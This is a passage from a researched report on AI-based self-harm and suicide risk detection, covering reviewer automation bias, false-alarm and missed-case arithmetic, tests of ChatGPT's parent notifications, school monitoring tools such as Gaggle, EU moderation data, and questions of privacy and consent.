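A company could show the software's prediction only when it is likely to be right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating patients with serious breathing problems. The researchers already knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. Clinicians instead saw a message that the model deferred to them. The table covers the decisions where the model's prediction was likely to mislead.

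| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the prediction prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. The clinicians had confirmed that they understood the message, yet some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. A reviewer who reads "no severity estimate" could similarly assume that a case is not severe.

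#### Judging before seeing the software's view

A reviewer could record a severity level before seeing the software's level and reasons. In the guitar case, they would read the conversation before seeing suicide suggested as the explanation. If reviewers then changed their minds, the company would have a record of their first and revised judgements and could check which were right more often.

None of the experiments above tested this remedy. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians read each case before they saw the model's predictions, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy. Reading the case first is therefore probably not enough. Committing to an answer before seeing the predictions might make a difference, but the clinicians did not have to do that.

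Judging first would also take time. If it added one minute to a five-minute review, a reviewer would complete 10 cases an hour instead of 12. With 20 flags arriving every hour, the queue would grow by 10 an hour instead of 8. The reviewer would also know from the start that the software had flagged the case. A company could weaken that hint by mixing in some unflagged conversations, but this would add work and further reduce privacy.

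### What carries over to self-harm

Tags that speed up hate speech moderation may do little for self-harm review. A hate speech moderator can see all the words they have to check against a rule, while a self-harm reviewer has to judge the danger to a person they cannot question, and probably spends most of the time reading the conversation. Even if the 7.4% time saving did carry over, a reviewer would complete about 13 cases an hour instead of 12, and the queue would still grow by seven cases an hour.

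Self-harm reviewers also rarely learn whether they were right. If a company alerts a parent and nothing happens, the alert may have been unnecessary or may have saved a life. This makes it hard for reviewers to learn when the software makes mistakes. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians who had used similar tools before coped better with hidden predictions. They were also more likely to be physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. If it does, self-harm reviewers would have few chances to gain the same benefit.

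*The humanitarian AI paradox* warns that automation bias may grow under time pressure and among non-specialist workers. Both conditions can apply to self-harm review. A remedy that takes half a minute uses little of OpenAI's one-hour target, but the delay adds up when many cases are waiting. Companies could reserve slower displays for ambiguous cases, though they would need a reliable way to identify those cases.

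Field studies of crisis workers are only a partial substitute for experiments with reviewers. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) used interviews and 27,778 messages edited by counsellors to examine an AI assistant that helped write replies on a crisis hotline in India. Edits can show whether counsellors accept the assistant's wording, but not whether the assistant made them better or worse at recognising danger.

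### A trial for self-harm review

A useful trial would give people who already review self-harm cases a set of such cases with explanations that are sometimes wrong. Planting wrong explanations in live cases would be too dangerous, so the trial should start with simulated conversations or old ones that people have agreed to share. Each reviewer could use all five displays below in random order, with different conversations for each display.

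| Display | What the reviewer sees with the conversation |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing else |
| Highlights | The software's severity level and highlighted words |
| Written reason | The software's severity level and a paragraph supporting it |
| Both sides | Evidence for a higher and a lower level, with no recommendation |
| Judge first | Nothing until the reviewer records a level, then the evidence for both sides |

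The planted errors should include risk ratings that are too low as well as too high, because false reassurance may do more harm than a false alarm. Many should be wrong by only one severity level. The conversations should also include some high-risk cases that the software scored too low to flag.

To provide a reference standard, at least three clinicians should grade every conversation independently, without seeing the software's output. They could use a scale like the one in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a 2026 study in which clinicians rated simulated users' current suicide risk as none, low, high or imminent, with a definition for each level. The researchers should separately report cases where the clinicians disagree, since it would be unfair to mark a reviewer wrong when experts are divided.

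A panel of clinicians would still be judging only text. A clinician could also interview a smaller group of volunteers on the same day, using the C-SSRS, and arrange care if needed. These interviews would show how often everyone who reads the text misjudges the person's risk.

The main outcome should be the share of high-risk cases that reviewers close without action. Researchers should also measure unnecessary alerts, review time, reviewers' distress, and how often reviewers follow wrong explanations or reject correct ones. They should compare results between groups of users. Overall accuracy is not enough, because a display could improve it by preventing many unnecessary alerts while causing reviewers to miss a few people in danger.

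A rough formula gives the number of high-risk judgements needed for each display:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of high-risk cases missed with two displays, and the factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 judgements per display. With 25 reviewers, that is 36 high-risk conversations each per display, or 180 each across all five displays. The exact number would depend on how much the reviewers differ.

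If a third of the conversations were high-risk, each reviewer would read 540 in total, which would take 45 hours at five minutes each. The researchers should spread the reading over several weeks and let reviewers stop at any time. They could then compare the best displays on live cases, without planted errors, and have a clinician promptly recheck a random sample of the cases that reviewers close.

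## How often the system is wrong, and in which direction

A better display can help reviewers only with the cases that reach them. Because so few users are at risk, most of those cases could be false alarms. Field evidence on false alarms comes mainly from schools, while evidence on missed cases comes mainly from testers posing as teenagers.

### From prevalence to precision

Precision depends on recall, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of users who are real cases. Call prevalence p, recall r and specificity s. Among N users, pN are real cases, and the software flags a share r of them. The other (1 − p)N users are not, and the software wrongly flags a share (1 − s) of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags makes N cancel out:

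precision = pr ÷ [pr + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. If those people count as the real cases, there are about 1,500 in every million weekly users. Suppose the software has 95% recall and 99% specificity, rates invented for this example.

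The software would flag 1,425 of the 1,500 and miss 75. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Of the 11,410 flags, 1,425 would be correct, a precision of about 12.5%, so about seven in every eight flags would be wrong.

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 13.1%. Specificity matters far more here. For half of the flags to be correct at 95% recall, the software would need a specificity of about 99.86%.

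Even 99% is a demanding standard for software that scores every message separately. To keep the chance of a false flag at 1% for someone who sends 100 messages in a week, the software can wrongly flag only about one message in 10,000. At that rate, if false flags were random, the user would have a 41% chance of at least one in 52 weeks. In practice, the software would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and nurses.

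### What a reviewer adds and loses

Now suppose a reviewer examines all 11,410 flags and is right 90% of the time, both on real cases and on false alarms. The reviewer would uphold about 1,283 of the correct flags and 999 of the wrong ones. Precision would rise to about 56%, but the reviewer would close about 142 real cases that the software had caught, so recall would fall from 95% to about 86%.

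Odds give a quick way to check this. There is one real case for every 666 other users. A flag multiplies those odds by r ÷ (1 − s), or 95, which raises them to about 1 to 7. A reviewer's agreement multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which raises them to about 9 to 7.

Adding a second reviewer with the same accuracy can push the errors in either direction, depending on the rule for disagreements.

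| Who must be concerned before the company acts | Real cases acted on | False alarms acted on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% | 95% |
| Software and one reviewer | 1,283 | 999 | 56% | 86% |
| Software and both of two reviewers | 1,154 | 100 | 92% | 77% |
| Software and either of two reviewers | 1,411 | 1,897 | 43% | 94% |

Gaggle's two-stage review resembles the rule that both reviewers must be concerned. Meta's rule for ambiguous cases pushes the errors the other way.

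These figures all assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's and of each other's. That is unlikely, because a harmless message that the software wrongly flags often resembles one that shows real risk. If the reviewer were right about only 70% of the false alarms, precision after one review would be 30%, not 56%.

#### The hours it would take

At five minutes each, reviewing 11,410 flags would take 951 hours a week, 832 of them spent on false alarms. That is full-time work for about 27 people reading 35 hours a week. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) cites a claim that ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. Reviewing the flags from that many users at these rates would take about 27,000 people.

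OpenAI's small review team has less to read because notifications cover only linked teenagers and adults with a trusted contact. A company can also reduce the work by raising the threshold for flags. If a stricter setting had 60% recall and 99.9% specificity, reviewers would receive about 1,900 flags per million users, and nearly half would be correct. Reading them would take 158 hours, but the software would miss 600 real cases instead of 75.

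### How far to trust the 0.15%

OpenAI warns that its estimate "may change materially" as its methods improve. Precision in the first calculation would fall to 6.7% if the true share were half as large and rise to 22% if it were twice as large.

The estimate also depends on software, and OpenAI accepts that it will produce some false positives. Software with the invented error rates would flag 1.14% of users, more than seven times OpenAI's estimate. So either OpenAI's measuring system wrongly flags far fewer than 1% of users or OpenAI corrects the count afterwards, and it does not explain which. Whatever software chooses cases for reviewers may have quite different error rates.

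Counting only explicit cases also leaves out people who express risk indirectly. In Wang and colleagues' study of Chinese group chats, 37.6% of the high-risk excerpts contained only indirect expressions. If the same were true of ChatGPT users, there would be about 2,400 real cases per million. Software that caught 95% of the explicit cases and none of the others would have a recall of 59%.

### False alarms in schools

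Schools are one of the few places where outsiders have been able to count false alarms, because reporters can request public records. Lurye (2025) explains in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, the original Associated Press report on Lawrence, Kansas, that technology companies do not disclose their false-alert rates. The public can learn these rates only if schools keep their own count.

Officials at Lawrence Public Schools judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts over ten months to be non-issues, which means precision was a little over one-third. The district tells families that Gaggle combines artificial intelligence with trained safety experts, so a person had probably already checked those alerts. The Lawrence figure is therefore more comparable to the 56% in the example than to the 12.5%.

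However, the alerts also covered subjects other than self-harm, so precision for self-harm alone could be higher or lower than one-third. Some of the false alarms came from a photography class, where the software mistook students' pictures for nudity. A mistake closer to self-harm detection involved Natasha Torkzaban, then a student, who told the AP that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

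The 200 or so false alarms from homework look like the easiest to prevent, since software or a reviewer could check whether a document was an assignment. Preventing all of them would have raised precision only to about 40%, or roughly 400 correct alerts out of the remaining 1,000.

The rate also depends on how a district sets up and uses the product. In December 2023, soon after the rollout, the superintendent said staff had been unprepared and overwhelmed because they had too little training, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. Officials later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. They also say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which a count of false alarms does not include.

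The Lawrence school district has replaced Gaggle with Managed Methods, a tool with nearly identical capabilities, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment*. The district did not announce the change, and when the newspaper requested records about it, the district delayed for months and asked for thousands of dollars. Repeating the AP's count for the new tool could be difficult.

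Other districts' figures are hard to compare with Lawrence's. Polk County in Florida, with more than 100,000 students, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, or about ten a month. Lawrence received about 120 a month. Such a large gap probably reflects different settings, or different rules about which alerts to count, more than differences between the students.

#### What RAND found

For its "preliminary examination", *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), the research organisation RAND reviewed existing evidence and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others. One superintendent said the software can find students whom staff did not know to be at risk. According to K-12 Dive, RAND concluded that monitoring is one potentially useful way for schools to prevent suicide, though people interviewed were worried about the lack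 of research on accuracy.

Three of the researchers were blunter in a TIME essay, *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024). They wrote that no study had followed up flagged students to find out who was really at risk, and that no one had measured how many at-risk students the software failed to flag. RAND therefore offers no error rate in either direction. Its interviews are good evidence that the software sometimes finds a student in danger, but they cannot show how often.

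The essay also cites reports that monitoring software disproportionately flagged LGBTQ+ students' searches, and a 2023 study in which the software flagged searches about Malcolm X and the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington. This is a reason to distrust averages, because a district could have a tolerable false-alarm rate overall while one group of students received most of the false alarms.

Individual cases don't show how common false alarms are. Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* (2024) describes a false alarm about self-harm in a Delaware district. GoGuardian Beacon flagged an elementary school pupil who had searched for "how to die", and a school counsellor received a phone call. It is hard to argue, though, that the software should have ignored the search.

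Large totals published by vendors do not help much in estimating error rates either. MMGuardian, an app that parents install on a child's phone, has identified over 1.5 million cases of possible imminent suicide risk. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* notes that nobody has independently validated these alerts, because the company keeps its algorithm secret. In schools, outsiders often cannot tell what would count as an error. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*, a summary of the review by O'Daffer and colleagues, says that companies generally did not define "concerning activity" clearly.

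### Parents who received no alert

Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested whether OpenAI's notifications reach parents and published the results in October 2026. The testing ran from July to late September, before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for 13- to 17-year-olds' accounts.

For the main experiment, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They then posed as four fictional teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. No parent account received a notification.

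Notifications did arrive during a separate set of tests, in which testers used two older accounts for weeks to see how ChatGPT answered mental health questions.

| Accounts | What testers sent | Notifications to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | Conversations of up to an hour, all with explicit disclosures | None |
| One 13-year-old's account, before the launch | 990 prompts over several weeks | Two: one three hours and one three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
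| Another 13-year-old's account, after the launch | 450 prompts | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

According to Common Sense Media's report, discussions of up to an hour produced no alerts, but the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* says that "only a handful of alerts" followed them. The handful must be the four notifications from the two older accounts, three about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating.

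#### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI objects that the testers started too early. It told Common Sense Media that notifications can't work until about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and it has since added this to a help page. Common Sense Media found that testers had linked some accounts less than three hours before testing and others more than three hours before, and it stands by its interpretation.

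The objection justifies ignoring only the accounts that testers had linked too recently. How much we can conclude from the others depends on how many there were. Suppose there were six. If OpenAI's system notified parents after half of such conversations, the chance of no notifications from six would be under 2%. If it notified them after a quarter, the chance would be about 18%. Six accounts would therefore be enough to seriously doubt a claim that the system is reliable, but not to show that it never works.

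#### Whether account history explains the difference

Common Sense Media concludes that notifications seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one disclosure is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a crisis without triggering a notification to a parent.

The evidence fits that explanation, but it fits others too. The older accounts contained hundreds more messages that could have triggered OpenAI's system. At least one of them was a paid account, while the new ones were free. The linking delay may have prevented alerts from some of the new accounts, but it cannot have affected an older one for weeks. Running the same conversation on new and old accounts of the same type, all linked a day in advance, would distinguish between these explanations.

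The older accounts produced four notifications for 792 prompts that psychiatrists had decided in advance warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline. That rate, about 0.5%, should not be read as recall, because the prompts covered many conditions besides suicide and self-harm, and a prompt can warrant a helpline number without warranting a message to a parent. OpenAI might also reasonably send one notification about a whole series of messages. But on the account tested after the launch, neither notification gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated when the testers went on discussing the same subjects, so a parent who took a notification for a misunderstanding would have had no second warning about that subject.

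In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. It said it was adjusting its thresholds. A classifier that underestimates severity would also miss cases when used to alert parents, though that is a different task from blocking replies. Another OpenAI product, its moderation endpoint, erred in the opposite direction in Krishnan and colleagues' test.

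#### A comparison with specialised apps

Common Sense Media says that apps designed for teenagers' mental health did much better in its earlier evaluations, where an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. But such an app has an easier task, because many of its users have come for help. If one in ten of its users were a real case, software with the hypothetical 95% recall and 99% specificity used earlier would be right in 91% of its flags, compared with 12.5% on ChatGPT. A general chatbot that called parents as readily would probably alarm many more of them unnecessarily.

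ChatGPT's replies in the same tests contained both kinds of error. After the launch, it offered no helpline, professional or other medical resource in 26% of responses to prompts that warranted one, and in 12% of responses to such prompts about suicide and self-harm. It also offered a resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the psychiatrists judged that none warranted a crisis resource. An unnecessary referral does little harm on its own, but Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who see many of them will stop reading them. These errors are in the chatbot's replies, and a system that alerts parents could make quite different ones.

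### Recovery and support posts

On a social network, a false positive can remove a post that would have helped people. For example, someone might post, "Three years today since I last hurt myself. It does get easier." The post describes past self-harm without encouraging it, but it shares much of its vocabulary with posts that do encourage it. If software removed it, the author would lose the replies and other readers would lose a hopeful example.

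Offers of support can be wrongly flagged for the same reason. A reply that asks a friend directly whether they are thinking about suicide contains the words a simple filter looks for. A moderation system can also flag the help itself, as Llama Guard 3 did with counsellors who gave specialised advice.

Mistaken removals of helpful posts are easy to overlook. Anyone who sees a harmful post can report it, but often only the author knows that a helpful post was removed, and they may be reluctant to argue with a company about their own history of self-harm. A platform that measures success by how much it removes would also count these mistakes as successes.

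### Twelve million decisions in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. *How effectively do social networks moderate suicide and self-harm content*, a report by the British charity Molly Rose Foundation, analysed 12,194,588 decisions that six platforms recorded under "self-harm" between September 2023 and April 2024. The category also includes eating disorders.

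| Platform | Decisions | Fully automated | Partly automated | Not automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 9,004,437 | 5.9% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| TikTok | 2,892,658 | 86.3% | 0% | 13.7% |
| Facebook | 157,891 | 0% | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| Instagram | 117,615 | 0% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| X | 16,705 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Snapchat | 5,282 | Under 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% |

The platforms removed the content in 84% of these decisions, or about 10.2 million times. The analysis counts the decisions but does not test whether they were right. If only 1% of the removals were mistakes, the platforms would have wrongly taken down about 100,000 items in eight months, and some of those could have been recovery posts.

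Automation can also multiply a single mistake. Once Pinterest has decided that an image breaks its rules, software looks for other copies of it across the site. If a moderator misread a popular image about recovery, this process could remove every copy.

#### What the low counts mean

The foundation is more concerned about harmful material that platforms leave up. It argues that Facebook and Instagram find far too little of it, and its evidence is that together they recorded less than a tenth as many decisions as TikTok.

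That comparison depends on Meta's records being complete, and the foundation found reason to doubt that they are. In the first quarter of 2024, Facebook and Instagram recorded about 94,000 decisions in the EU database. But Meta voluntarily reported 12.9 million actions worldwide on the two platforms for the same quarter. If those were spread evenly across its users, about 1.2 million would have been in the EU, roughly matching TikTok's average of about 1.1 million decisions a quarter over the period. The companies may define an action differently, or Meta may have made a mistake in one set of figures. Until someone explains the gap, the low EU counts are weak evidence that Meta missed more.

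The age of the content is better evidence of missed cases. In a one-week sample from April 2024, 16% of Facebook's decisions concerned posts more than 100 days old, and 23% of Pinterest's concerned material that had been up for at least a year. The platforms had failed to act on these items until then, and the sample excludes anything they never found.

Other entries look wrong or tell researchers little. X classified everything it acted on as synthetic media, and Instagram classified 79% of what it acted on that way. Pinterest put all nine million of its decisions under "other". The foundation also had to collect much of the data from screenshots, using ChatGPT to read the numbers, because the database's export function was not working.

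The records come from the database's first eight months and are now more than two years old, so they are not reliable evidence about the platforms today. Measures such as Instagram's limits on teenagers' search results can also reduce how many people see harmful material without changing the number of removals.

### Why none of these figures is a full error rate

Measuring both kinds of error requires four counts: real cases the software flagged, real cases it missed, harmless cases it flagged, and harmless cases it didn't flag. Each source gives only some of these.

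| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence alerts | How many alerts of all kinds school officials thought were justified | Students at risk whom Gaggle never flagged |
| Common Sense Media's tests | Whether parents received notifications after scripted disclosures | False alarms, and how the system responds to real teenagers |
| EU moderation decisions | What platforms acted on | Whether they were right, and what they never found |
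| OpenAI's 0.15% | How many users' conversations contain explicit indicators | Which of those users were in danger |

The figures cannot be combined to fill the gaps, because they cover different products, populations and kinds of harm. For example, Lawrence's one-third precision cannot be paired with the results of a test on ChatGPT.

Missed cases are the hardest to count because someone has to look for them among everything the software did not flag. In the example of a million users, 75 missed cases lie among 988,590 unflagged people, or about one in 13,200. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 132,000 randomly chosen unflagged people to find ten missed cases. At five minutes per person, that would take 11,000 hours and expose the private messages of many people who had done nothing to attract attention.

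Reading conversations that scored just below the threshold would be a quicker way to find missed cases, since they are probably more common there. But it would overlook the people the software misjudges most badly, such as someone whose indirect farewell scored close to zero. A company would still need a random sample of low-scoring conversations to estimate how many such people there are.

Even a complete count would miss people who are at risk but have written nothing that shows it. Some people counted as false positives may also be more vulnerable than they appear. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group*, a long-term study of Norwegian adolescents, considers why people whom a model wrongly classifies as suicidal may have a higher risk of later suicidal behaviour than those it correctly classifies as not suicidal. Its models used psychological and social risk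 factors, not messages, so the finding may not apply to moderation. If it does, a school could have good reason to check on a student even when it correctly dismisses an alert about their essay as a non-issue.

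## Privacy, consent and the harm an intervention can do

A school that checks on a pupil after a false alarm may do some good, but by then several adults may have read something the pupil thought was private. People also lose privacy when a flag is correct. And whoever receives the alert can respond badly, for example by sending police to someone who only wanted to talk.

### The privacy cost of context

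A reviewer can usually judge a message better after reading what came before it. In the invented case of the writer who said that nobody would have to worry about them after Friday, an earlier message about moving to their sister's made an innocent reading more likely. To find that message, the reviewer might have to read a week of conversation, including details about the sister, who may never have used the chatbot.

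Reading more messages can sometimes protect privacy, though, by preventing mistaken alerts. In the example of a million weekly users, the software flagged 9,985 people who were not at risk. Company reviewers who read 20 messages for each of them would see about 200,000 private messages, compared with about 10,000 if they read only the flagged ones. If the extra reading let them dismiss 90% of the false alarms instead of 70%, the number of mistaken alerts to a parent, a friend or the police would fall from about 3,000 to about 1,000.

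A reviewer who reads a user's flagged messages may do little damage if the company keeps them confidential and stores them safely, but nobody can take back a mistaken alert to a parent.

Explanations can reduce how much a reviewer has to read, but they also create new sensitive records. A note such as "feels like a burden, has set a date" describes someone's mental health. If the note is wrong and the company keeps it, it could influence how a reviewer reads that person's next flag.

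### Who learns what

The table follows a flag from the software to the police. Few cases go through every step.

| Who | What they may learn |
|---|---|
| Software | Everything the service lets it scan |
| Company reviewer | The flagged words and often the conversation around them |
| Contractor | At Gaggle, a short excerpt or a long chat log, depending on whose account is right |
| Parent or trusted contact | With OpenAI, the general reason for concern, but none of the conversation |
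| School staff | The pupil's name and the flagged material |
| Police | Who the person is, where to find them and why someone is worried |

Police have the most power over what happens next, even though they may know the least about what the person wrote. Facebook has said that it scores posts, not the people who write them, and that if a score is too low for review, it deletes the score within 30 days. But the legal scholar Mason Marks points out in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that Facebook must connect a high score to a person before it can help police find them.

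#### The Vancouver records

Flagged material can end up outside the school district. Vancouver Public Schools accidentally sent reporters links to almost 3,500 documents with the students' names still on them (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*). The files included poems, college essays and role-play with chatbots, and students had written about depression, heartbreak, addiction and eating disorders.

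Gaggle has since changed its system to require a login for such links after 72 hours. It accepts some risk of a leak before then so that school emergency contacts, who often receive alerts on their phones late at night, can respond quickly.

In one year, the system flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At one arts school, it flagged about one in four. A leak from a system like this can therefore affect many students who were never in danger.

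### Who agreed to it

People whose messages a company scans have very different amounts of control over what happens to them.

| Person | Who agrees | Who chooses the recipient | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a trusted contact | The user, then the contact | The user | Either can end it at any time |
| Teenager linked to a parent on ChatGPT | The parent and the teenager | The recipient is the linked parent | The teenager can unlink, but the parent gets an alert |
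| Pupil on a school account | The school, sometimes with a form that parents sign | The school | May be impossible |
| Facebook user | The user, by accepting the general terms | Facebook | No separate choice |

Trusted Contact comes closest to informed consent because the user decides while calm, picks the person and receives a warning before any notice goes out. The user may still change their mind in a crisis. OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time but does not say what happens if they do so between the warning and the notice. Honouring the removal would respect the user's latest wish but could cut off help at the moment they had planned for.

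A linked teenager has less freedom, because a parent may make linking a condition of using ChatGPT, and The Decoder reports that parents are automatically notified if the teenager disconnects. According to Social Media Today's *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, Meta tells teenagers about its new parental alerts, so they at least know that a parent might hear, but this notice does not give them a choice.

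Pupils may not know they are being monitored. When schools in Durham, North Carolina, tried Gaggle in 2021, a teacher promised students that an assignment on mental health would be confidential. Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private a student had disclosed. A classmate, Glenn Thompson, told Bryan and Lurye that nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known about the software.

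In Owasso, Oklahoma, a father learned of Gaggle only when he asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop to school, a request the district refused. Adults' support for monitoring cannot replace students' consent. Most parents, teachers and administrators support monitoring for signs of harm, while students' attitudes are mixed, according to research that O'Daffer and colleagues cite.

Some designs give the person more say. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that tells a pupil it is concerned and asks, "did I get that right?" A pupil who says yes can specify whether they are thinking of hurting themselves or someone else, fear that someone will hurt them, or are worried about another person. The software then alerts school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. This lets the pupil correct a mistake without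 blocking the review, but a frightened pupil who falsely says no may wait up to a day before anyone reads the chat.

A bioethics paper, *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence*, proposes that social networks alert the user directly, offer help with a safety plan, and share data with mental health professionals only if the user has opted in.

### Why people objected to Samaritans Radar

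Unlike Trusted Contact, Radar let the person who wanted the alerts choose whom to monitor. Samaritans acknowledges that the software never notified the people being monitored or asked for their consent.

Radar scanned only public tweets, but its emails told followers that someone may be struggling, drawing their attention to tweets they might have scrolled past. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* quotes a petition to close the tool, which warned that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to step up abuse when their targets were especially low. The petition added that even people who meant well might not know how to help.

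Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) reported 1,200 signatures. One signer wrote that vulnerable people felt they had to choose between censoring themselves and leaving Twitter. Others told the BBC that the app made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable. These views came from people who chose to complain, and Radar ran for only ten days, so nobody could measure how many users censored themselves or left, or whether any bully used the app. The objections still identified a real flaw, because Samaritans could not check a subscriber's motives.

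In its apology, Samaritans said it should have consulted more widely. Its chief executive later said that Radar "was not the right online tool", according to Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently*.

### The argument over Facebook's programme

Facebook kept the alerts away from bullies by sending flagged posts to its own staff, but it still did not ask users individually for consent. Company researchers Gomes de Andrade, Pawson and colleagues defended the programme in the journal article *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They argued that people in distress benefit from hearing from those who care about them, and that Facebook was in a unique position to connect them through its friend networks.

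Barnett and Torous replied from a medical perspective in *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, a 2019 opinion article. They praised Facebook's aim but wanted the company to meet the standards of clinical research, including informed consent and review by outside experts, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*. Torous said the average user might not realise that the screening was happening. The pair also noted that outsiders knew little about the reviewers' credentials or the outcomes of about 3,500 calls to emergency services, The London Economic reports.

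Facebook replied that speed matters in an emergency and promised to be more open. It also said it was not collecting health data, because the software does not measure a person's overall risk. That distinction would matter little to someone the police had visited because of a post.

#### More data or less

Critics of the programme disagreed on a remedy. Marks reports that Barnett and Torous suggested a model for each user that would follow changes in that person's risk over time. A longer record of each user's posts might help software notice when they become unusual for that person. Marks objected that Facebook would have to keep a mental health profile of every user indefinitely, and that the profile would still fail to predict an impulsive attempt by someone who had never posted anything worrying.

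He also argued that Facebook lacks the most important data, which is whether the person later attempted suicide. It learns only what its reviewers decided, so more posts would not correct the underlying error. Marks would limit the monitoring to narrow circumstances, such as live streams of suicide attempts.

#### A doctor or a bystander

In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, the legal scholar James Toomey defends Facebook against Marks by comparing the company to a worried neighbour who calls the police. Neighbours do not need a medical licence or the person's consent, and they make mistakes too, so he argues that software is an improvement if it makes fewer. Toomey also opposes an opt-in system because he thinks people who decline are probably more likely to be suicidal than people who accept, though he admits the evidence could go either way.

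The comparison is strongest for a single post that plainly describes an emergency and weaker for a system that searches everybody's posts. A neighbour comes across a case by chance, while Facebook searches for cases, so its mistakes add to those that neighbours already make.

In *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) use an invented case to find where a bystander's role ends. Dave's company uses cameras to check bridges for structural damage. If he happens to see someone about to jump, he must call the rescue services, as anyone would, but he has no duty to watch for suicides. If he buys better cameras, has staff watch around the clock and goes to the bridge himself, he has taken on a rescue worker's job but isn't bound by the duty of confidentiality that comes with it.

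Halsband and Heinrichs accept that some suicidal people cannot choose freely, so intervening against their wishes can be justified. But they argue that the method must restrict those people's freedom as little as possible. Even a company with good intentions may therefore run software that flags suicide risk only if its reviewers keep what they learn confidential and independent experts can test how well the software works, including for minorities. The experts could work for a public authority, much as regulators examine new medicines, so Facebook would not have to publish its algorithm.

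This is a better basis for judging the programme than either comparison alone, because it allows a rescue without letting the company intervene however it likes. It also means that the case for the programme depends on evidence Facebook had not released.

### What can happen after an alert

#### Involuntary examination

Florida's Baker Act lets police take a person for a psychiatric examination against their will. Lurye found from officers' statements at public school board meetings that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County's schools led to 72 such cases over four years, or about one for every seven alerts.

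The law covers danger to oneself and danger to others, and the officers' figures do not separate the two. They also do not show how many of the 72 students were really in danger. The alerts may have prevented deaths if most were, but otherwise dozens of children were examined needlessly. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging, but he gives no figure. His organisation has sued a Florida school district over its use of the law.

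The Southern Poverty Law Center (2021) counted nearly 38,000 involuntary examinations of children across Florida in the 2018–19 school year. Software is not the main reason for these examinations, but its alerts feed into a system that already uses force heavily, so the same alert could have milder consequences elsewhere.

The arrests in Lurye's report followed apparent threats to other people, and none was in Polk County. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing people. Her mother says that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. State law requires schools to report threats of mass violence, and Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as he intended. Although the case did not involve a self-harm alert, it shows that a vendor cannot control what a school does with a flag.

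#### Police at the door

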